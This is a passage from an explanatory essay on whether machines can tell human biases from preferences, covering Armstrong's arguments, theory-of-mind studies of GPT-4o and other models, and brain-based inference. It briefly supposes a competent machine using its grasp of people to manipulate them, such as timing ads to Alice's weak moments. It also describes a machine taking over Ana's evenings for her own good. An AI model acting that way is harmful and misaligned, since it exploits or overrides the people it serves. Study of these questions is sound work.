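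To see how a learner could go wrong, suppose that D contains just two examples. A random number raises someone's offer for chocolate, which is a bias, and a delicious taste raises it, which is a preference. At least three rules fit both examples:

| Rule the learner might adopt | A rude seller lowers the offer | Hunger raises the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of numbers are biases | preference | preference |
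| Effects of anything but the product are biases | bias | bias |
| Effects that the buyer would disown are biases | depends on the buyer | usually a preference |

A more intelligent learner would find these rules sooner and work out more of their consequences, but it would have no better reason to choose one over another. Armstrong compares it to AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, which would still misclassify images if people gave it the wrong labels or too few examples of ambiguous cases. Intelligence helps a learner discover facts, but it can't replace a decision about what the word "bias" covers, and people themselves disagree about the rude seller.

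Designers could add the seller and the hunger to D, which would eliminate at least one of the rules. In the pessimistic scenario, they would have to do this again in every new area, and the machine would make large mistakes wherever they hadn't yet supplied labels.

D′ may not help such a learner much, because psychologists and novelists write for readers who already have a *theory of mind*, an understanding of what people typically believe and want. Armstrong discusses a remark he attributes to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader wonders whether the quotation is genuine, what wars Herodotus had known and how much he was exaggerating, and uses a theory of mind to answer.

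To copy the part of the human brain that interprets other people, the learner would first have to find it, and that part may be as entangled with the rest of the brain as preferences are. Armstrong concludes that, in the pessimistic scenario, there is no principled way to work out the human theory of mind without starting from it.

A commenter on a related post suggested that a learner trained only to predict might arrive at the concept of a preference without any labels. A hockey game, for example, is much easier to describe by assuming that each team wants to get the puck into a particular net. When the teams switch ends, changing that one assumption explains everything the players do differently. Armstrong replied that a division that comes naturally to people may not be simple for something without their theory of mind, and that the question should be tested empirically.

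### What language models have learned

Language models make it possible to look for one. They learn to predict text, and their training data includes a large part of D′. Later training on people's ratings of their answers adds something like D.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that GPT-4 could already judge, about as well as most people can, which outcomes people would consider good. He took this as evidence that human values are easier to specify than earlier writers on AI risk had suggested, since designers could use the model's judgements as the specification. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of those writers, replied that he had been worried about making a machine pursue human values, not about making it able to predict them. Others doubted that the model's judgements would stay reliable if a powerful machine searched for outcomes that the model rated highly.

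Barnett did not claim that a machine that understands human values will care about them, so part of this dispute was about what the earlier writers meant. The rest depends on three separate abilities: having a concept such as preference or bias, applying it in unfamiliar cases, and acting on it.

A direct test of whether models have these concepts would give people and models the same choices, such as offers made after seeing a random number or after a public insult, and compare which ones each group calls mistakes. The available evidence is less direct. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched people on tests of false belief. In such a test, a character looks for something where she left it because she doesn't know that someone has moved it.

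*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o, with a large set of real human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people made. People make the same mistake about each other, and the models' inferences from someone else's choices were highly correlated with people's inferences.

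The models therefore seem to have learned something like Lewis's principle of rationalisation from text. This is what Armstrong hoped for, if the aim is to judge people as other people do. It is less helpful for finding errors, because a learner that expects people to be more rational than they are will interpret their mistakes as preferences, and might conclude, for instance, that Ana likes her sofa.

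Small changes to a familiar test can make a model fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3.5 passed standard false-belief tests but failed altered versions, including ones where a bag is transparent, so a character can see what is in it. Later work attributed many such errors to a poor grasp of the physical world rather than an inability to represent beliefs.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to preference inference. In the first task, a character, Jason, stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about what is in them and likes one or both kinds of fruit. GPT-4o predicted which container he would open for each of the 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and tastes. Its answers best matched a rule that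 combined beliefs, desires and the effort of walking. The test was fairly easy, though, because this rule picks the box 85 per cent of the time.

The researchers then set the same problem at a film festival. Action and romance films replace apples and oranges, and one film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Each case in one task has an exact counterpart in the other, so a model with a general understanding of wants and beliefs should answer both the same way. The researchers also showed GPT-4o what the character did and asked what he believed or wanted.

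| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes | 0.78 |
| What he wants | 0.18 |
| What he believes and wants | 0.39 |

The correlation for wants, which matters most for a preference learner, was close to zero. GPT-4o's inferences were also inconsistent with its predictions, since after inferring a want from an action, it did not reliably predict that action from the want.

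These results come from a single model tested in November 2024, and there are much stronger models now. It also isn't obvious that waiting another 85 minutes for a film is as unpleasant as walking 50 steps, so a sensible person might answer the two tasks differently. The study didn't measure how closely people's own answers would match.

A model can also have the concept of a preference but be poor at predicting what people prefer. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 language models judged which of two pieces of creative or other subjective writing people had preferred. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time on average, when guessing would give 50. Reward models, which are trained on examples of people's preferences, were right 58.2 per cent of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that language models comparing answers chose the flattering one about 75 to 85 per cent of the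 time, while people chose it about half the time. A machine that used such judgements to fill gaps in Ana's preferences would overestimate how much she likes people to agree with her.

One way to check inferred preferences is to put them into words and ask the person about them. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), about 450 people faced moral dilemmas and a similar number chose between films. They then rated summaries of their own preferences from two versions of a model, and predictions on which the versions disagreed. This method lets Ana correct a machine that has wrongly inferred that she loves her sofa. But her approval shows only that she endorses the description, and she might endorse it because it flatters her.

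**Testing a person for a particular bias.** A machine that talks to someone for months could also run small experiments. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed with fixed but unknown probabilities. The user learns from the results, but an observer sees only the choices.

In their simplest kind of bias, the user recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then appears to succeed with probability

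ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

If u = 0.9, v = 0.3 and μ = 0.5, then ν = 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6. The user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option works 60 per cent of the time, so the observer can't tell them apart however long it watches.

With confirmation bias, by contrast, the user discounts failures more heavily the surer they are that an option is good. The observer can test for this bias by making a favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a user with a strong confirmation bias will probably stick with it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of forced failures makes the test as accurate as the observer likes, provided the user starts out confident enough. The same test can be useless for the simpler bias, for example when v = 0, because both users then recognise every failure.

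This shows that a precise description of a bias can help a learner a lot. It also shows that the description has to define failure, and here the researchers chose the definition. If a cooking app classes a burnt dish as a failure and the user keeps making it, the user may have a confirmation bias or may like the dish burnt.

A language model may predict what someone will do and then fail to use the prediction. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where a person who notices that an opponent always plays rock will both predict rock and play paper. *DialToM* (2026) cites two other benchmarks, RecToM and SimpleToM, on which leading models kept track of what characters believed but did worse when they had to apply that knowledge. According to *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), the models in SimpleToM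 often failed to predict what a character would do next or to judge whether it was appropriate, a task close to recognising a mistake. The gap may be partly due to how people use the models, since *BASIS* (2026) found that models generally solved more tasks when they explicitly used the mental states they had inferred.

All these are failures of competence, and better models may overcome them. Yudkowsky worries about a competent machine that uses its understanding of people for some other purpose, as a company would if it timed its donut advertisements to reach Alice when she was least able to resist them. A machine could score highly on any of these tests and still do this.

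Even a machine that wanted to serve people could interfere too much if it had an accurate idea of their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann define *overriding* someone's reward function as putting them in a situation where their own choices serve it badly. Suppose weak-willed Ana is better off by 1 each time she trains, and she trains four evenings in thirty. A machine that took over her evenings and always sent her to the gym would gain her another 26. By this definition, the machine would override her reward function by leaving her alone, but not by taking over. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. So besides bias and preference, the machine needs everyday concepts such as interference, which people also apply without being able to define.

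### Evidence from inside the person

The learner might find out more by looking inside people than by watching them, as with Alice's two poker programs. Armstrong distinguished three levels of access, which the table applies to a chess program.

| Level of access | What the learner can examine | For a chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | What the system does in every situation | Every move it would make |
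| White-box | The steps that produce this behaviour | The code, with random letters in place of all the names |
| Structured white-box | What the parts mean | The code, with names such as "value of this position" |

The theorem about reward functions concerns black-box access, where the learner sees only behaviour. Choosing the simplest algorithm is often a good way to decide between algorithms that produce the same behaviour, but simplicity is a bad guide to labelling an algorithm's parts. The simplest labelling of a brain may apply "beliefs" and "preferences" to parts that only pass information along and label everything else "choosing what to do", which is another version of the planner that ignores all preferences.

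Armstrong's remedy is to add requirements that anything must meet to get the label. For example, new information should change preferences more slowly than beliefs, and a sudden change in someone's preferences should usually come with a personal crisis. A red face and shouting should go with anger. Each requirement rules out some labellings, but somebody has to supply it, so the requirements are normative assumptions about what happens inside the head. People already rely on such assumptions when they see a speaker freeze on stage and conclude that he is frightened.

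In his 2019 proposal, Armstrong looked for preferences in people's mental models of particular situations. A *partial preference* compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect. For instance, someone at the entrance to a dark alley imagines walking down it and being robbed, and prefers the version in which they aren't. This gets around the theorem because two people with the same policy can imagine different things. Two versions of Ana might both fail to get up for a workout, though one pictures it with dread and the other with pleasure. Armstrong acknowledged that this definition is a choice and that nothing in nature requires it.

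To use the everyday concepts of bias and preference, the learner has to know what the activity in someone's brain stands for. Armstrong suggested testing this by prediction. If a pattern of activity stands for danger in the street, detecting the pattern should help the learner predict whether danger is there. The learner also has to keep its patterns simple, because a complicated enough pattern can match anything.

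Even when a learner has the right patterns, it may not be clear how to extend a preference to new cases. Someone who likes "natural" food may like it because it is healthy, traditional and clean to produce. These qualities usually go together, but a new food could have only one. Similarly, some people who object to genetically modified crops would accept the same crop from selective breeding, while others distrust any attempt to redesign plants. The learner has to find out which concern is behind the objection.

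Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic difficulty. In a comment on Armstrong's 2020 post, he asked whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. He later put the point in terms of a program with variables a, b, c and d. None of them need be a preference. It may be that

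preferences = f(a, b, c, d)

where the program itself never computes f, and only the people watching it do. A car's reliability is similar. It depends on the engine, the brakes and the wiring, but a mechanic who took the car apart would not find it among the pieces.

Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting a system, and said this also holds when people interpret each other. He thought the concept might still turn out to be a natural one, after some work on defining it. If Byrnes is right, a better scan of Ana's brain gives the learner more accurate values for a, b, c and d but no information about f. The learner would have to learn f by studying how the people who use it judge one another. The American and Indian adults in Miller's study may not have been using the same f.
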